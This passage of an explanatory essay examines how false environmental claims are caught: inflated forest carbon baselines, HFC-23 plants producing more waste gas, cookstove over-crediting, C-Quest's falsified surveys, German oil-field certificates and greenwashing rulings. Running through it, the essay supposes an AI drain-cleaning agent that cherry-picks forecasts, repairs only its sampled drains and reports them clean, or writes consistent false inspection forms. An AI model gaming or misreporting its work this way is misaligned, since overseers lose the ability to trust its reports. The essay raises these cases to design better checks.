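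A developer could therefore pick a method that gave a high baseline, follow it correctly and pass an honest audit. Swinfield and colleagues found that a different approved method would often have given a more credible result. For four projects, one of the existing methods produced estimates that did not differ significantly from the independent ones.

Some forecasting models had already done poorly at reproducing past deforestation. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that measured how well the models for nine projects did this. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the best scored 11.7% and three scored below 1%. Many baselines with scores this low still counted as "validated", which sounds to a buyer as if someone had found the forecast accurate.

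Developers also chose how much to deduct for leakage. In a review of 75 projects, they deducted an average of 2.6% for people who moved their clearing elsewhere and 4.4% for effects through timber and food markets. Published estimates of leakage from forestry average 39.6%, but they vary too widely to establish the right deduction for any one project.

### Baselines that the developer doesn't set

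Newer rules take the forecast away from the developer. Under Verra's method VM0048 and the separate ART TREES standard, the baseline starts from average deforestation across a whole state or country over the previous five or six years. Data providers with no stake in the number of credits do the analysis. Developers can no longer hand-pick a reference region, which was a large part of the problem.

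A regional baseline is still a forecast. Swinfield and colleagues cite research in which actual deforestation in places without a scheme differed from such predictions by as much as 100%. These errors would roughly cancel out if places joined at random, but a government has more reason to join when it expects deforestation to fall anyway, and then the average of past years will be too high a baseline. VM0048 still allows computer models to divide a regional baseline among individual projects.

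California's regulator has done something similar for longer, crediting landowners whose forests hold more carbon than a regional average. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues replaced those averages with ones that better reflected local tree species. They found that the programme had issued about 30 million credits too many, or 29% of those they examined (*Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, 2022). Although landowners couldn't change the average, they could enrol land where the trees naturally hold more carbon than the region as a whole.

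The 29% excess can't be compared directly with the tenfold one because the two figures measure different things. Badgley and colleagues tested only whether the average suited the land, not whether the owners would have cut the trees down without the credits. *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits* mentions journalists' investigations that suggest some of the projects may have changed nothing.

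Most of the researchers favour instead calculating the baseline for issuing credits after the fact, from what happened in matched areas. Verra has already adopted this approach for some projects that improve the management of existing forests. Developers would get paid no later than they do now, because they already have to wait for the observed loss. But they would know less about how many credits to expect, which makes it harder to raise money at the start.

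Matched areas also have weaknesses. West and colleagues warned in 2023 that somebody could deliberately degrade the comparison forest to make a project look good, and that suitable forest may run out over a long project. The dispute over savanna in the Congo also shows how much the result depends on the match. The best evidence for the approach comes from simulated landscapes, where researchers know the true effect and can check whether the method recovers it. There is little evidence yet from credits that developers have sold. According to the University of Cambridge, the new generation of forest rules was not fully in use by April 2026.

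### Plants that made more waste gas

Forest developers could only inflate a forecast, but some chemical plants could raise their baseline by producing more waste gas. Plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23 as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, plants could earn credits by destroying HFC-23 instead of releasing it, and each tonne counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The credits could be worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas.

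A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, with waste gas equal to 1.5% of that, can destroy 150 tonnes of the gas and earn about 1.76 million credits. If it runs the process less carefully and the waste rises to 3%, it earns about 3.51 million. The meters are accurate and the plant does destroy the gas, but half of that gas would not have existed without the credits. The rules for developing countries capped the creditable waste at 3%, so a plant that could run at 1.5% could still earn more credits by running at 3%.

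Researchers found the pattern in the projects' monitoring reports, which listed how much refrigerant and waste gas each plant produced. Lambert Schneider reported in 2011 that some plants in developing countries generated less HFC-23 while they could not claim credits for it, and more once they could again. In 2015 Schneider and Anja Kollmuss published *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, which also covered sulphur hexafluoride, another very strong greenhouse gas. They found that all the Russian projects had increased their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once producing more could earn them more credits.

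The timing is the important evidence, as it was for the American air monitors that ran one day in six. A high waste ratio could have an innocent technical cause, but such a cause would be unlikely to come and go with the crediting rules. An auditor who checked only the meters in a single year would have found nothing wrong.

A drain contractor could do the same even with an accurate weighbridge. If the city pays by the tonne of silt, a crew can dump yesterday's load into the next drain, collect it again and be paid for it twice.

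### A baseline for the drains

The drain agent's claim that its work prevented floods also depends on a baseline. Suppose the agent predicts that 100 streets will flood, 40 do, and it claims to have saved 60. If flooding on similar streets with uncleaned drains suggests that only 45 would have flooded, it saved five. An AI agent could make this problem worse than a human consultant would, because it can easily run a forecast hundreds of ways and report the version that makes its work look best. The city should therefore settle the method before the agent sees the results, or have someone else make the forecast.

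The city could also draw lots to decide which neighbourhoods the crews clean before the first storms and which they clean afterwards. The forest researchers lacked this option because the protected forests had not been chosen by lot. The difference in flooding between the two groups would then estimate the effect of the cleaning without a forecast. The city would have to hold the draw itself, because an agent that picked the order could start with the streets least likely to flood. It should also draw whole drainage areas rather than single streets, since water from a blocked street can run into a clean one.

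Some residents would have to wait, and a dry season might show no difference. The city could reasonably do this once to learn whether cleaning drains is worth the money. After that, it could pay the agent for clear drains, which an inspector can check.

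## Cookstove and oil-field credits with invented evidence

The forest developers' counts of lost trees were roughly right, and their largest errors were in their forecasts. In two other carbon markets, the evidence about what was on the ground was in doubt. C-Quest Capital, an American company that sold credits for efficient cookstoves, has admitted reporting false data about the stoves. In Germany, authorities suspect that fuel suppliers received credits for nonexistent or ineligible projects at Chinese oil fields.

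### How a stove becomes a credit

About 2.4 billion people cook with smoky solid fuels or kerosene. A more efficient stove burns less wood for the same meal, so a developer who distributes such stoves can sell the avoided emissions as credits. In simplified form,

credits per year = N × a × u × w × r × c

- N is the number of stoves distributed.
- a is the share of them still in use.
- u is the share of meals that those households cook on the new stove.
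- w is the wood, in tonnes, that a household would save in a year by cooking everything on it.
- r is the share of that wood which people cut faster than it regrows. (Where trees grow back, they reabsorb the carbon, so saving their wood earns nothing.)
- c is the carbon dioxide from burning a tonne of wood, about 1.75 tonnes.

The terms are multiplied together, so several moderate errors can produce a very large one. *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) compared projects' reports of stove use with the findings of independent studies of similar projects. The example below uses the paper's averages for a and u. The other numbers are invented, but the threefold gap in r matches the average gap in the paper.

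| | Developer's figures | Independent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Stoves distributed (N) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Still in use (a) | 86% | 58% |
| Meals cooked on the new stove (u) | 98% | 52% |
| Wood saved per household (w) | 1 tonne | 1 tonne |
| Wood that doesn't regrow (r) | 90% | 30% |
| Credits per year | about 13,300 | about 1,600 |

The developer gets more than eight times as many credits as the independent figures support, although nothing in the first column looks absurd.

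### Asking people whether they use the stove

The figures for a and u often come from surveys by people the developer has hired. The default survey in one method, AMS-II-G, asks only whether a household used the new stove in the last week or month. If the household says yes, the project earns credits as if every meal had been cooked on that stove for the whole crediting period of one or two years. The credits are discounted if the household says it also used the old stove.

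People tend to give surveyors the answer they think the surveyor wants, which can double reported stove use. Many also keep using their old stove alongside the new one. Projects reported that households still cooked 2% of meals on the old stove, but independent studies found 68%. In those studies, staff with no link to the project visited households repeatedly and checked their answers against photographs, field tests or monitors attached to the stoves.

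Developers can also choose their sources for how much wood a family used to burn and what share of it doesn't regrow. Researchers had published sound estimates of that share eight years earlier, but every project in the sample used a higher one. Some projects recorded how much fuel their customers bought and then left those records out of the calculation. As in Gujarat, the party being inspected hires the inspector.

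### Five methods compared

Gill-Wiehl and colleagues recalculated the credits of 51 projects in 25 countries, which accounted for 40% of all credits issued under the methods they studied. They replaced doubtful inputs with ranges from the literature and ran the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. The projects had received 26.7 million credits, 9.2 times the roughly 2.9 million they calculated (95% confidence interval for the ratio: 7.0 to 11.5).

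One error reduces the number of credits, but not by enough to offset the others. The methods from the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) assume that families would otherwise have burned fossil fuel, a workaround for an early agreement that barred credits for reduced deforestation.

| Method and fuel | How it tracks stove and fuel use | Times over-credited (95% interval) | Projects |
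|---|---|---|---|
| CDM AMS-II-G, firewood | Surveys, and a laboratory test of the stove | 23.5 (0–49.3) | 13 |
| Gold Standard simplified, firewood | Surveys, and an efficiency test | 19.8 (2.5–37.2) | 9 |
| Gold Standard TPDDTEC, firewood | Staff weigh the fuel in a sample of homes; surveys for stoves in use | 8.9 (0–26.9) | 9 |
| CDM AMS-I-E, ethanol | Surveys, sometimes with weighed fuel | 5.4 (3.2–7.6) | 4 |
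| Gold Standard metered, wood pellets | Meters or sales records for every household | 1.5 (0.6–2.4) | 3 |

The intervals for single methods are wide, and three of them include 1, the value for accurate crediting. The total is much more certain than the estimate in any row of the table.

Weighing the fuel works better than asking, but families may cook differently while a visitor is there to weigh it. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues cite a study suggesting that this effect can be large, and they allowed for use of the new stove to fall by up to 53% after the visitors left.

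Metered fuel did best by far, but the evidence is thin. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues had only three such projects, and apparently none had received credits under the method when they chose their sample. They also accepted the metered figures without correction, so their result can't show whether anyone tampers with the meters or the sales records. The remaining excess came mostly from the share of wood that doesn't regrow and from families cooking more once they had a better stove. A fuel meter can't measure the first of these, because it depends on the forest.

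People in the trade object mainly to the proposed remedy. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues want carbon money to go only to stoves clean enough to protect health, which excludes nearly all improved firewood stoves. *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting in the cookstoves sector*, by Roth, Masera and colleagues, four cookstove practitioners and researchers, welcomes the scrutiny of current programmes but opposes this restriction. They have a point, since a family that gathers its wood for free may be unable to keep buying pellets. But their objection is about whom to help, and it doesn't change the estimate of 9.2. A developer can also count firewood stoves more honestly without meters, by using repeated surveys or cautious figures from the literature, and the second option costs nothing.

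### What C-Quest admitted

Surveys can be biased even when the developer is honest, but C-Quest Capital (legally CQC Impact Investors) went beyond bias. It was among the world's largest developers of carbon projects and had managed the installation of millions of stoves. Down To Earth's *Discredited again* reports that between 2022 and 2023, the credits it received grew by 354% and it rose from 11th to first in a ranking of household-device project developers.

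In October 2024, C-Quest settled with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American market regulator. In the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2024), the company admits that it repeatedly and intentionally gave false information about its stove projects to a carbon registry and outside auditors. It overstated how much people used the stoves and how efficient they were, and received millions more credits than it should have. It also admits that it intentionally or recklessly made false statements about projects that handed out LED light bulbs. Staff called the falsification "managing" the data, and compliance personnel were among those who knew about it and took part.

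C-Quest had also helped create the method for calculating its stove credits. The auditors received false inputs to that method, and the registry issued credits after the reports came in. The CFTC doesn't accuse the auditors of taking part. An auditor can properly check whether survey results lead to the right number of credits and still approve credits based on invented results.

### What prosecutors allege

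The company's admissions leave open who was responsible. On 2 October 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced fraud charges against Kenneth Newcombe, C-Quest's founder and former chief executive, and Tridip Goswami, who ran its carbon accounting (*U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*).

Prosecutors say that in August 2021, surveys from two projects in Malawi and two in Zambia showed only about half the expected savings. Newcombe allegedly called this "a disaster for us", and Goswami later wrote that the only option left was "to 'revise' the survey results". They and the chief operating officer, Jason Steele, allegedly agreed to change the numbers and found someone outside the company to fill in survey forms to match.

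The second allegation concerns the number of working stoves. C-Quest had expanded quickly, and some of its partners installed stoves badly, put them in suburbs although the project covered rural areas, or claimed stoves they had never installed. Surveyors visited a small sample of homes, and the company applied the result to the whole project. When the surveyors found a stove missing or broken, employees allegedly rebuilt it and reported it as working.

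Suppose a project has 100,000 stoves, and surveyors visit 100 homes and find 30 stoves broken. The developer should claim credits for about 70,000 stoves. If it repairs those 30 and reports that all 100 work, it can claim credits for all 100,000, so each repair adds credits for 1,000 stoves. An auditor who later returned to the same 100 homes would find every stove working, so the auditor would have to sample new homes. Returning to the sites the auditors had visited, as the Gujarat back-checks did, works when the original reading was false.

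An AI agent could make the same mistake with good intentions. If the drain agent is told to fix any problem it finds, it may send a crew to each blocked drain in its quality sample and then report that the sample is clean. The repairs are useful, but the city needs to know how many of the sampled drains were blocked before the crews arrived.

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), a separate civil case against Newcombe, alleges that in September 2022 he saw a disappointing result and named a higher target for credits per household, and that staff altered the survey data to reach it. In November 2023 he signed a statement that the project's information was true. He also sat on the registry's board of directors during these years.

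### How the case came out, and where it stands

People inside C-Quest discovered the falsification. According to the CFTC's complaint, colleagues who learned of it confronted Newcombe, who denied or played down his part. Channel 4 (2024) reports that he resigned in early 2024, and that in June the new management announced it had found wrongdoing and reported it to the police and Verra. Verra said it would suspend 27 cookstove projects.

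Prosecutors say they had not known about the misconduct before the company reported it. They declined to charge C-Quest, citing its disclosure, its cooperation, and its agreement to cancel or void as many credits as it had improperly obtained. The company also agreed to pay $1 million in the CFTC case, according to MLex's *US CFTC files first voluntary carbon credits fraud cases* (2024). New managers have an interest in blaming their predecessors, but this disclosure also led the company to give up credits it could have sold.

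Steele pleaded guilty to three counts of conspiracy and is cooperating with prosecutors. OPIS's *US Attorneys Unseal Criminal Fraud Charges Against Former CQC Executives* reports that a spokesperson for Newcombe denied the charges and that OPIS could not immediately reach Goswami. The claims about the emails and the rebuilt stoves are still allegations against Newcombe and Goswami.

In December 2024 a judge delayed their trial while Newcombe underwent cancer treatment, as Carbon Pulse's *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial* (2024) reports. The judge declined the government's later request to speed up the case, as Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case* (2025) reports, and the next hearing moved to 2026. As of August 2026 the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *United States v. Newcombe* listed nothing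 after the indictment. The database isn't a court docket and could have missed a hearing. But a verdict in the first American criminal case of this size over voluntary credits would probably have drawn attention, so the charges most likely remain untried in December 2026.

### Oil fields that German officials could not visit

Companies that sell fuel in Germany have to reduce its greenhouse gas emissions. From 2018 they could meet part of this requirement with upstream emission reductions (UERs), which are cuts made where oil and gas are extracted, for instance by burning off less waste gas. A project had to be newly built and reduce emissions that would otherwise have continued, according to S&P Global's *Germany suspends UER certificates from eight Chinese projects* (2024).

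Private European firms audited the projects, and the German Environment Agency decided whether to approve the certificates. Many of the projects were in China, where the agency had no inspectors and depended on what the auditors and the project companies sent. Even after suspicion arose, it needed consent to inspect a site. Brussels Signal's *Germany blocks CO2 vouchers for oil companies over fraud concerns in China* (2024) reports that only five of the 21 projects under review in September 2024 had fully agreed to an on-site inspection. A refusal means that nobody independent has seen the site, but it doesn't prove that the site is empty, because an oil company can have honest reasons to keep foreign visitors out. The agency could have made access a condition of approval from the start.

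The environment ministry first heard of irregularities at one project in an email on 11 October 2023, according to a Bundestag paper. Biofuel producers were also complaining, because cheap certificates took away their customers. In July 2024 the television programme ZDF Frontal reported that investigators had searched three German audit firms. According to the Bundestag paper, some of the projects existed only in documents.

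Berlin prosecutors were investigating 17 managers and employees of audit firms on suspicion of fraudulently deceiving the agency about whether projects existed, or at least whether they qualified. The C-Quest documents describe auditors who received false data, whereas the German investigators were asking whether auditors had helped to supply such data. An investigation is not a finding of guilt, and an auditor who never visits a site can also be deceived about it.

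### From 45 suspect projects to eight refusals

The German Environment Agency hired a law firm whose partner firm in China served as its "eyes and ears" at the sites. The agency also used satellite images. It refused certificates for one project because images and technical analysis showed that work had begun too early for the project to count as new. In other cases, it confronted the companies with its findings and threatened to inspect the site. The agency says this kept unjustified certificates for 159,574 tonnes off the market.

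The agency announced on 6 September 2024 that it would issue no certificates for eight Chinese projects, which had claimed about 215,000 tonnes (*UBA refuses to approve certificates for eight UER projects*, 2024). The applicants had already withdrawn seven of them. Insurance Journal's *Germany Cracks Down on China Green Fraud in Deepening Scandal* (2024) values the rejected certificates at €18 million, or roughly €84 a tonne, so a project that existed only on paper could be very profitable.

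The law firm found grounds for suspicion at 45 of the 66 projects in China. Table.Media's *Fraud in China* (2024) reports that Dirk Messner, the agency's president, said he wanted to reverse all 45 approvals and described what was probably a "deceptive contract system". Reversing them was only a goal, and the eight refusals are the only firm count from the time. Reversing an old approval is harder than refusing a new one, because a fuel supplier may already have used the certificates to meet its quota. In December 2024 a parliamentary committee was still taking lawyers' advice on when the state could withdraw such approvals. By then the government had closed the scheme to new projects.

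### Checks from outside the file

Both sets of credits had complete paperwork and an auditor's approval. Evidence from people and images that the developers didn't control showed that the claims were false, and the kind of evidence needed depended on the claim. A dated satellite image can show when someone built an oil installation, which is large and stays in place, but not whether a family in Malawi cooked on a particular stove in 2021. Without independent visits at the time, only somebody who had seen the original survey answers could show that the company had changed them.

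Visits would have caught some of this early. If the suspicions about 45 of the 66 Chinese projects are right, three visits chosen at random would have had a 97% chance of including at least one bad project. But visits don't reveal every fault. A visitor can't tell by looking at a pump that it is two years too old to qualify, so checking its age takes old images or purchase records. A real, new installation that earns credits under two schemes would pass both a visit and an age check, and only comparing the schemes' lists would reveal the problem.

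Tips can expose any of these faults, and American regulators actively seek them. Larsen, Calabro and Pantano (2024) note in *Willkie Farr Discusses Real Fraud Claims for Fake Carbon Credits* that the CFTC has asked whistleblowers to report "ghost" credits and double counting. But tips come late or not at all. C-Quest's admitted misconduct began in or after 2019 and became public in 2024, and Germany's scheme ran for about five years before the first email reached the ministry. Informants also have their own motives. The biofuel producers stood to gain from the scandal, so they had reason to look closely and the agency had reason to check what they said.

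An AI agent makes tips about false records scarcer because it can falsify them alone. To falsify its surveys, C-Quest allegedly needed executives, field staff and a helper to fill in the forms, and any of them could have talked. An agent can write 1,960 consistent inspection forms in an afternoon. The people most likely to know that drain 614 is full are the crew who skipped it, the contractor who lost the bid and the residents of the street. If they can report problems only to the agent, the city may never hear from them, so the city should give them a telephone number that one of its employees answers.

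## How regulators caught false sustainability claims

C-Quest's survey data were false, so insiders had to expose the company. Records were more helpful in the five cases below, in which companies made misleading environmental claims to sell funds, bed linen, bin bags and flights. In most of these cases, the company's own documents contradicted its advertising.

| Case | Claim | Evidence against it | Early warning or exposure | Penalty | Time from claim to decision |
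|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWS, US and Germany | Analysts weighed environmental and social factors in their research | The firm's own check of research notes | A former executive's allegations | $19 million and €25 million | 5 years (US), 6½ years (Germany) |
| Vanguard, Australia | An "ethically conscious" fund screened its bonds | The firm's emails and fund data | A certifier's private warning, then the firm's own report to the regulator | A$12.9 million | 6 years |
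| Kohl's and Walmart, US | Textiles were made of bamboo | The adverts and the legal definition of rayon | The regulator's campaign against such labels | $2.5 million and $3 million | At least 7 years (Kohl's) |
| Clorox, Australia | Bags were 50% "ocean plastic" | The supplier's description of the plastic | The regulator's investigation | A$8.25 million | Almost 4 years |
| KLM, Netherlands | Flying with KLM helped create a more sustainable future | The adverts' wording and KLM's own explanations | A ruling by an advertising committee | None | 20 months from the summons |

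### Claims that the company's own records contradicted

DWS, the asset management arm of Deutsche Bank, told investors that its analysts had to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors. In August 2021 its former sustainability chief, Desiree Fixler, alleged that the firm had misrepresented how much of its money it invested this way, according to ESG Today's *Deutsche Bank's DWS Fined $27 Million for Greenwashing*. About 50 German officials raided DWS and Deutsche Bank in May 2022, Hetzner (2022) reports.

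DWS staff had already checked a sample of research notes from January to November 2020 and found that only about 54% of the notes on shares and 21% of the notes on bonds mentioned ESG criteria. These figures come from *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023), an order by the American markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). After this check, the firm left its ESG policy on its website and kept giving prospective clients the same answers.

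The percentages only measure what analysts wrote down. An analyst could have considered a company's emissions without mentioning them, or mentioned them without changing the recommendation. But the SEC didn't need to establish how often either happened. American investment advisers must have procedures to keep their public statements accurate, and negligence is enough for a violation. DWS had no formal process to confirm that its staff used the ESG rating tool it advertised. In a magazine interview that the firm paid for, an executive said "every" investment team used the tool. The firm's marketing reviewers changed the word to "most", which DWS would also have struggled to prove, but the magazine printed "every" and DWS didn't notice.

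DWS paid $19 million without admitting or denying the findings. The $25 million in the title of the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) includes $6 million for a separate matter. Frankfurt prosecutors also fined DWS €25 million in April 2025 for what Banking Dive calls a "negligent infringement". The firm accepted the fine and conceded that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant", according to AFP's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025).

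Vanguard's Australian bond fund followed an index that was meant to exclude companies involved in industries such as fossil fuels and alcohol. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (2024) records that in February 2021, about 74% of the fund by value had not been screened. Much of the fund was in government bonds, and the screen covered only companies, and not all of them. Vanguard stated in the fund's formal documents that the screening applied to companies, but implied in a press release, a video interview and a presentation that it applied to everything.

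In August 2018, the month the fund launched, Vanguard applied for a certificate from the Responsible Investment Association Australasia, an industry body. That same month, the association concluded that the fund's description did not accurately match its strategy, and put the screened share at 15–16%. A Vanguard analyst replied that it was 48%. The February 2021 figure implies 26%, so both estimates were probably well off, although the fund's holdings may have changed in between.

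That October, a senior Vanguard manager asked Bloomberg, which ran the index, to correct a fact sheet that wrongly listed government bonds as screened. In December the same manager gave the interview and the presentation, which misled investors in much the same way. The judge found that Vanguard had made these statements and the press release with reckless disregard for their accuracy, but he did not consider it reckless in the formal documents. The team that knew about the limits of the screening was not the team responsible for the documents, and Vanguard had no rule for passing on such problems. When the head of risk learned of the problem in February 2021, the firm stopped trading in part of the fund and reported itself to the regulator.

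Something similar could happen with the drain agent if one AI model inspects the photographs and another writes the report. The first might record that half of the pictures are too dark to judge, and the second might never read that note.

Clorox sold bin bags in Australia under the headline "50% Ocean Plastic Recycled", with a picture of a wave. The recycled plastic came from Indonesian communities without formal waste collection, up to 50 km from the shore. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Clorox Australia Pty Limited* (2025), the supplier used "ocean plastic" for several categories of plastic and classed this material as "ocean bound". In April 2021, after a New Zealand retailer asked what the bags contained, the supplier confirmed to Clorox that essentially none of the plastic had been recovered from the ocean.

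The back of the pack explained this in small print. At least two senior managers wanted the front to say "ocean bound" as well, and the company agreed to change it. But repacking the bags would have delayed the launch, so Clorox sold the first batches as they were. Later packs added the words in smaller type and kept the headline, which the parties agreed was still misleading. The judge accepted that Clorox had not intended to mislead and had believed the bags would help reduce ocean plastic. Clorox sold more than 2.2 million packs, so the penalty comes to at most about A$3.75 per pack.

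### A product that a laboratory could test

Manufacturers can make rayon from bamboo by dissolving the plant's cellulose in chemicals and forcing the solution through small holes to form fibres. The result is rayon whether the cellulose comes from bamboo, wood or cotton, so American law requires sellers to call it rayon or viscose.

In January 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent letters to 78 companies, including Kohl's and Walmart, that it suspected of selling rayon as bamboo (FTC, 2010). The FTC's *United States of America v. Kohl's Inc* (2022) alleges that Kohl's advertised rayon as bamboo from at least 2015, and stopped some of this advertising only after the agency asked it for information. Both retailers settled in 2022, and the Justice Department says the orders bar them from making misleading or unsubstantiated environmental claims of this kind.

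This was the easiest of the five claims to test independently, because a laboratory can distinguish rayon from a natural plant fibre. But the complaint against Kohl's did not need a test of the sheets. It relied on the company's adverts, the legal definition of rayon and the known chemistry of making it. That chemistry also undermined the environmental claims. Kohl's correctly labelled one of its own pillows "rayon from bamboo" but also called it "gentle on the planet", although making rayon involves hazardous chemicals.

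Testing the fabric would be less useful if the dispute were over whether the rayon came from bamboo. Dissolving the cellulose removes most of what distinguishes one plant from another, so a buyer would probably have to rely on the factory's purchase records.

### Adverts judged on their wording

KLM's campaign contained little factual content that could be measured. One billboard at Amsterdam's airport showed a child on a swing in front of water and mountains and invited travellers to join the airline in "creating a more sustainable future". The campaign group Fossielvrij (Fossil Free) sued over 19 adverts in July 2022, a few months after the Dutch Advertising Code Committee had found KLM's claims misleading. In March 2024, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled that many of the adverts were misleading and unlawful. Peters & Peters' *Dutch court rules KLM breached consumer laws with misleading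 environmental claims* puts the number at 15.

The court objected to the billboard because it didn't say what the environmental benefit was or how flying with KLM contributed to it. KLM pointed out that it gave more detail on its website, where it also admitted that aviation was far from sustainable, but the court did not think this made up for the billboard's vague message.

Other adverts described real measures, such as newer aircraft and alternative fuel. The Amsterdam District Court accepted that KLM was making an effort, but KLM's own explanations showed that these measures had so far reduced emissions only marginally and that alternative fuel covered less than 1% of its consumption. By comparing the adverts with those explanations, the court could judge that phrases such as "a big step" gave too rosy a picture, without measuring KLM's emissions.

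KLM had already dropped the adverts, and the court did not order it to publish a correction. The airline can still advertise flights and describe its climate ambitions, as long as it does so honestly and concretely.

### When the records are false too

Investigators compared DWS's, Vanguard's and Clorox's statements with internal or suppliers' records. They judged the bamboo adverts against a legal definition and KLM's adverts against the airline's own explanations. None of these five cases depended on a regulator's own measurement of the product or its effects, but the Volkswagen case required measurements on the road.

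Five well-known cases can't show how regulators usually work. Regulators may prefer cases they can prove from documents, because these need no site visits and a company can hardly dismiss its own emails as biased. ASIC, the Australian regulator that sued Vanguard, relied on documents Vanguard had handed over and facts both sides had agreed on.

This method works only if someone recorded the truth. If Clorox's supplier had bought ordinary new plastic, its records could still have said "ocean bound", and comparing them with the packaging would have exposed the smaller error but not the substitution.

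Vanguard's records were probably accurate because people needed them for their work. Its staff needed to know which bonds the index screened so they could answer questions about the fund, and Clorox had to know which plastic it was buying. Records that an AI agent writes to support its own report aren't used for anything else. When checking the drain agent, the city should give more weight to documents that someone else needed to get right, such as the disposal site's invoices for silt, because a contractor would usually notice if it had been charged for 40 tonnes and delivered ten.

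### Proof before a claim or penalties afterwards

The law can require a company to prove a claim before publishing it, or let the company publish freely and punish it if the claim is false. Many systems combine the two. The complaint against Kohl's, for example, alleges that its claims were false, misleading or "not substantiated at the time". A company that makes an environmental claim in America therefore needs its evidence on the day it publishes, even if nobody asks for it until years later.

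Dutch law, which follows an EU directive, also makes the trader prove that a disputed claim is correct, so Fossielvrij did not have to calculate the climate effect of KLM's measures. Without this rule, a vague claim could be safer for a company than a precise one, because a critic would have to work out what it meant before disproving it.

A stricter system would have an independent verifier approve each claim before customers see it. This might have helped in the Vanguard case, where the certifier found the main problem by comparing the fund's description with its strategy. If the fund had needed the certifier's approval to launch, Vanguard would have had to correct the description in 2018 instead of 2021. In that time, the number of investors grew from 12 to 959.

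But every honest company would also have to pay for approval and wait for it. If an inspection cost the city $20 a drain, inspecting all 1,960 before accepting the agent's report would cost $39,200, while a back-check of 59 would cost $1,180. Approval in advance also has the weaknesses seen in Gujarat and the carbon markets if companies choose and pay their verifiers, or if the verifiers see only the company's file.

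Penalties cost honest companies less, but they deter only if the expected fine exceeds the gain. Vanguard's fund earned about A$1.03 million in revenue from 2018 to 2020. Even if the misleading claims had brought in all of it, a fine of A$12.9 million would have outweighed the gain as long as the chance of being caught was above 8%. The fund lost money every year, but the judge found that the claims had also improved Vanguard's reputation, a benefit nobody could quantify. The calculation also assumes that a company knows in advance how large the fine will be. ASIC called this fine its highest yet for greenwashing, so a firm in 2018 would have had little reason to expect it.

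Penalties can also take a long time. The FTC used its power to seek civil penalties from companies that know it has already ruled a practice unlawful. The FTC says it could hold the retailers responsible because its 2010 letters gave them that knowledge. This method is fair to companies that have made an honest mistake, but here the penalties came 12 years after the warning.

### Europe's rules since September 2026

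EU Directive 2024/825, on empowering consumers for the green transition, began to apply on 27 September 2026. It adds several practices to the list of those that are always unfair. A company may no longer

- use a general term such as "green" or "environmentally friendly" unless it can show recognised excellent environmental performance,
- make a claim about a whole product when it is true of only one part,
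- say that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive climate impact because the company has bought carbon offsets, or
- display a sustainability label that comes from neither a public authority nor a certification scheme with independent monitoring.

Claims about future performance also need a detailed public plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert has to check progress regularly.

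These rules would have made some of the earlier cases simpler. A European shop could not call a pillow "gentle on the planet" without strong evidence of its overall environmental performance. KLM sold a service called CO2ZERO, which it said let customers offset the emissions from their flights. Under the new rules, a court could reject a claim that the offsets made a flight climate-neutral without examining their quality, which avoids the dispute over forest baselines.

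The directive mostly governs what companies can say, though, and does not provide inspectors to check the facts. A specific claim such as "50% of this plastic came from Indonesian villages" could satisfy the wording rules and still be false. The rules have also applied for only about ten weeks, too short a time to judge how well national authorities enforce them.

The Green Claims Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2023, would have gone further by requiring companies to back explicit environmental claims with scientific evidence and have an accredited verifier check them before publication. In June 2025 the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, partly because of the burden on very small businesses, and the final negotiations were called off. The proposal has been stalled since, so the EU has tighter rules on wording but no general requirement that claims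 be approved in advance.

### Software that reads adverts

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) uses software to look for misleading adverts without waiting for complaints. The software collects adverts from the internet, and machine-learning models pick out those likely to break the rules for staff to review. In December 2023, the ASA ruled against adverts by Air France, Lufthansa and Etihad that the software had found. Lufthansa's advert invited people to "fly more sustainably", very close to KLM's wording.

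According to the ASA's annual report for 2024, the software processed 28 million adverts that year. Companies changed or withdrew almost 34,000 adverts after the ASA acted, and 94% of these, or roughly one for every 900 adverts processed, came from proactive work that used the software. The figures cover everything from gambling to cosmetics, so they don't show how common false environmental claims are. They also don't show how many misleading adverts the software missed.

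The software is well suited to claims like KLM's, where the problem is visible in the advert. It would have had more difficulty with Vanguard's, because the words "ethically conscious" don't show that 74% of the fund is unscreened. A model could compare the advert with the fund's holdings, much as Yang and colleagues' detector compares an agent's report with its log, but the regulator would first have to obtain the holdings. The ASA can't fine companies, so a company that has to withdraw an advert may lose little more than the cost of making it.

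### Whether strict rules make companies say less

Companies that fear a lawsuit may stop talking about their environmental work even when their claims are true, a practice known as greenhushing. Customers would then find it harder to choose better products, and companies would have less reason to improve them. KLM made a related argument in court, saying it had to communicate its ambitions because it needed support from customers, governments and competitors to achieve them.

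Some evidence supports the objection. In 2022 South Pole, a company that sells carbon credits and climate advice, surveyed about 1,200 companies and found that roughly a quarter of those with science-based climate targets did not plan to publicise them. But South Pole has an interest in the subject, and its survey measured intentions and didn't show that regulation was the reason. Some companies may have kept quiet because they expected to miss their targets. And if a rule mostly stops companies from making false claims, it is working as intended.

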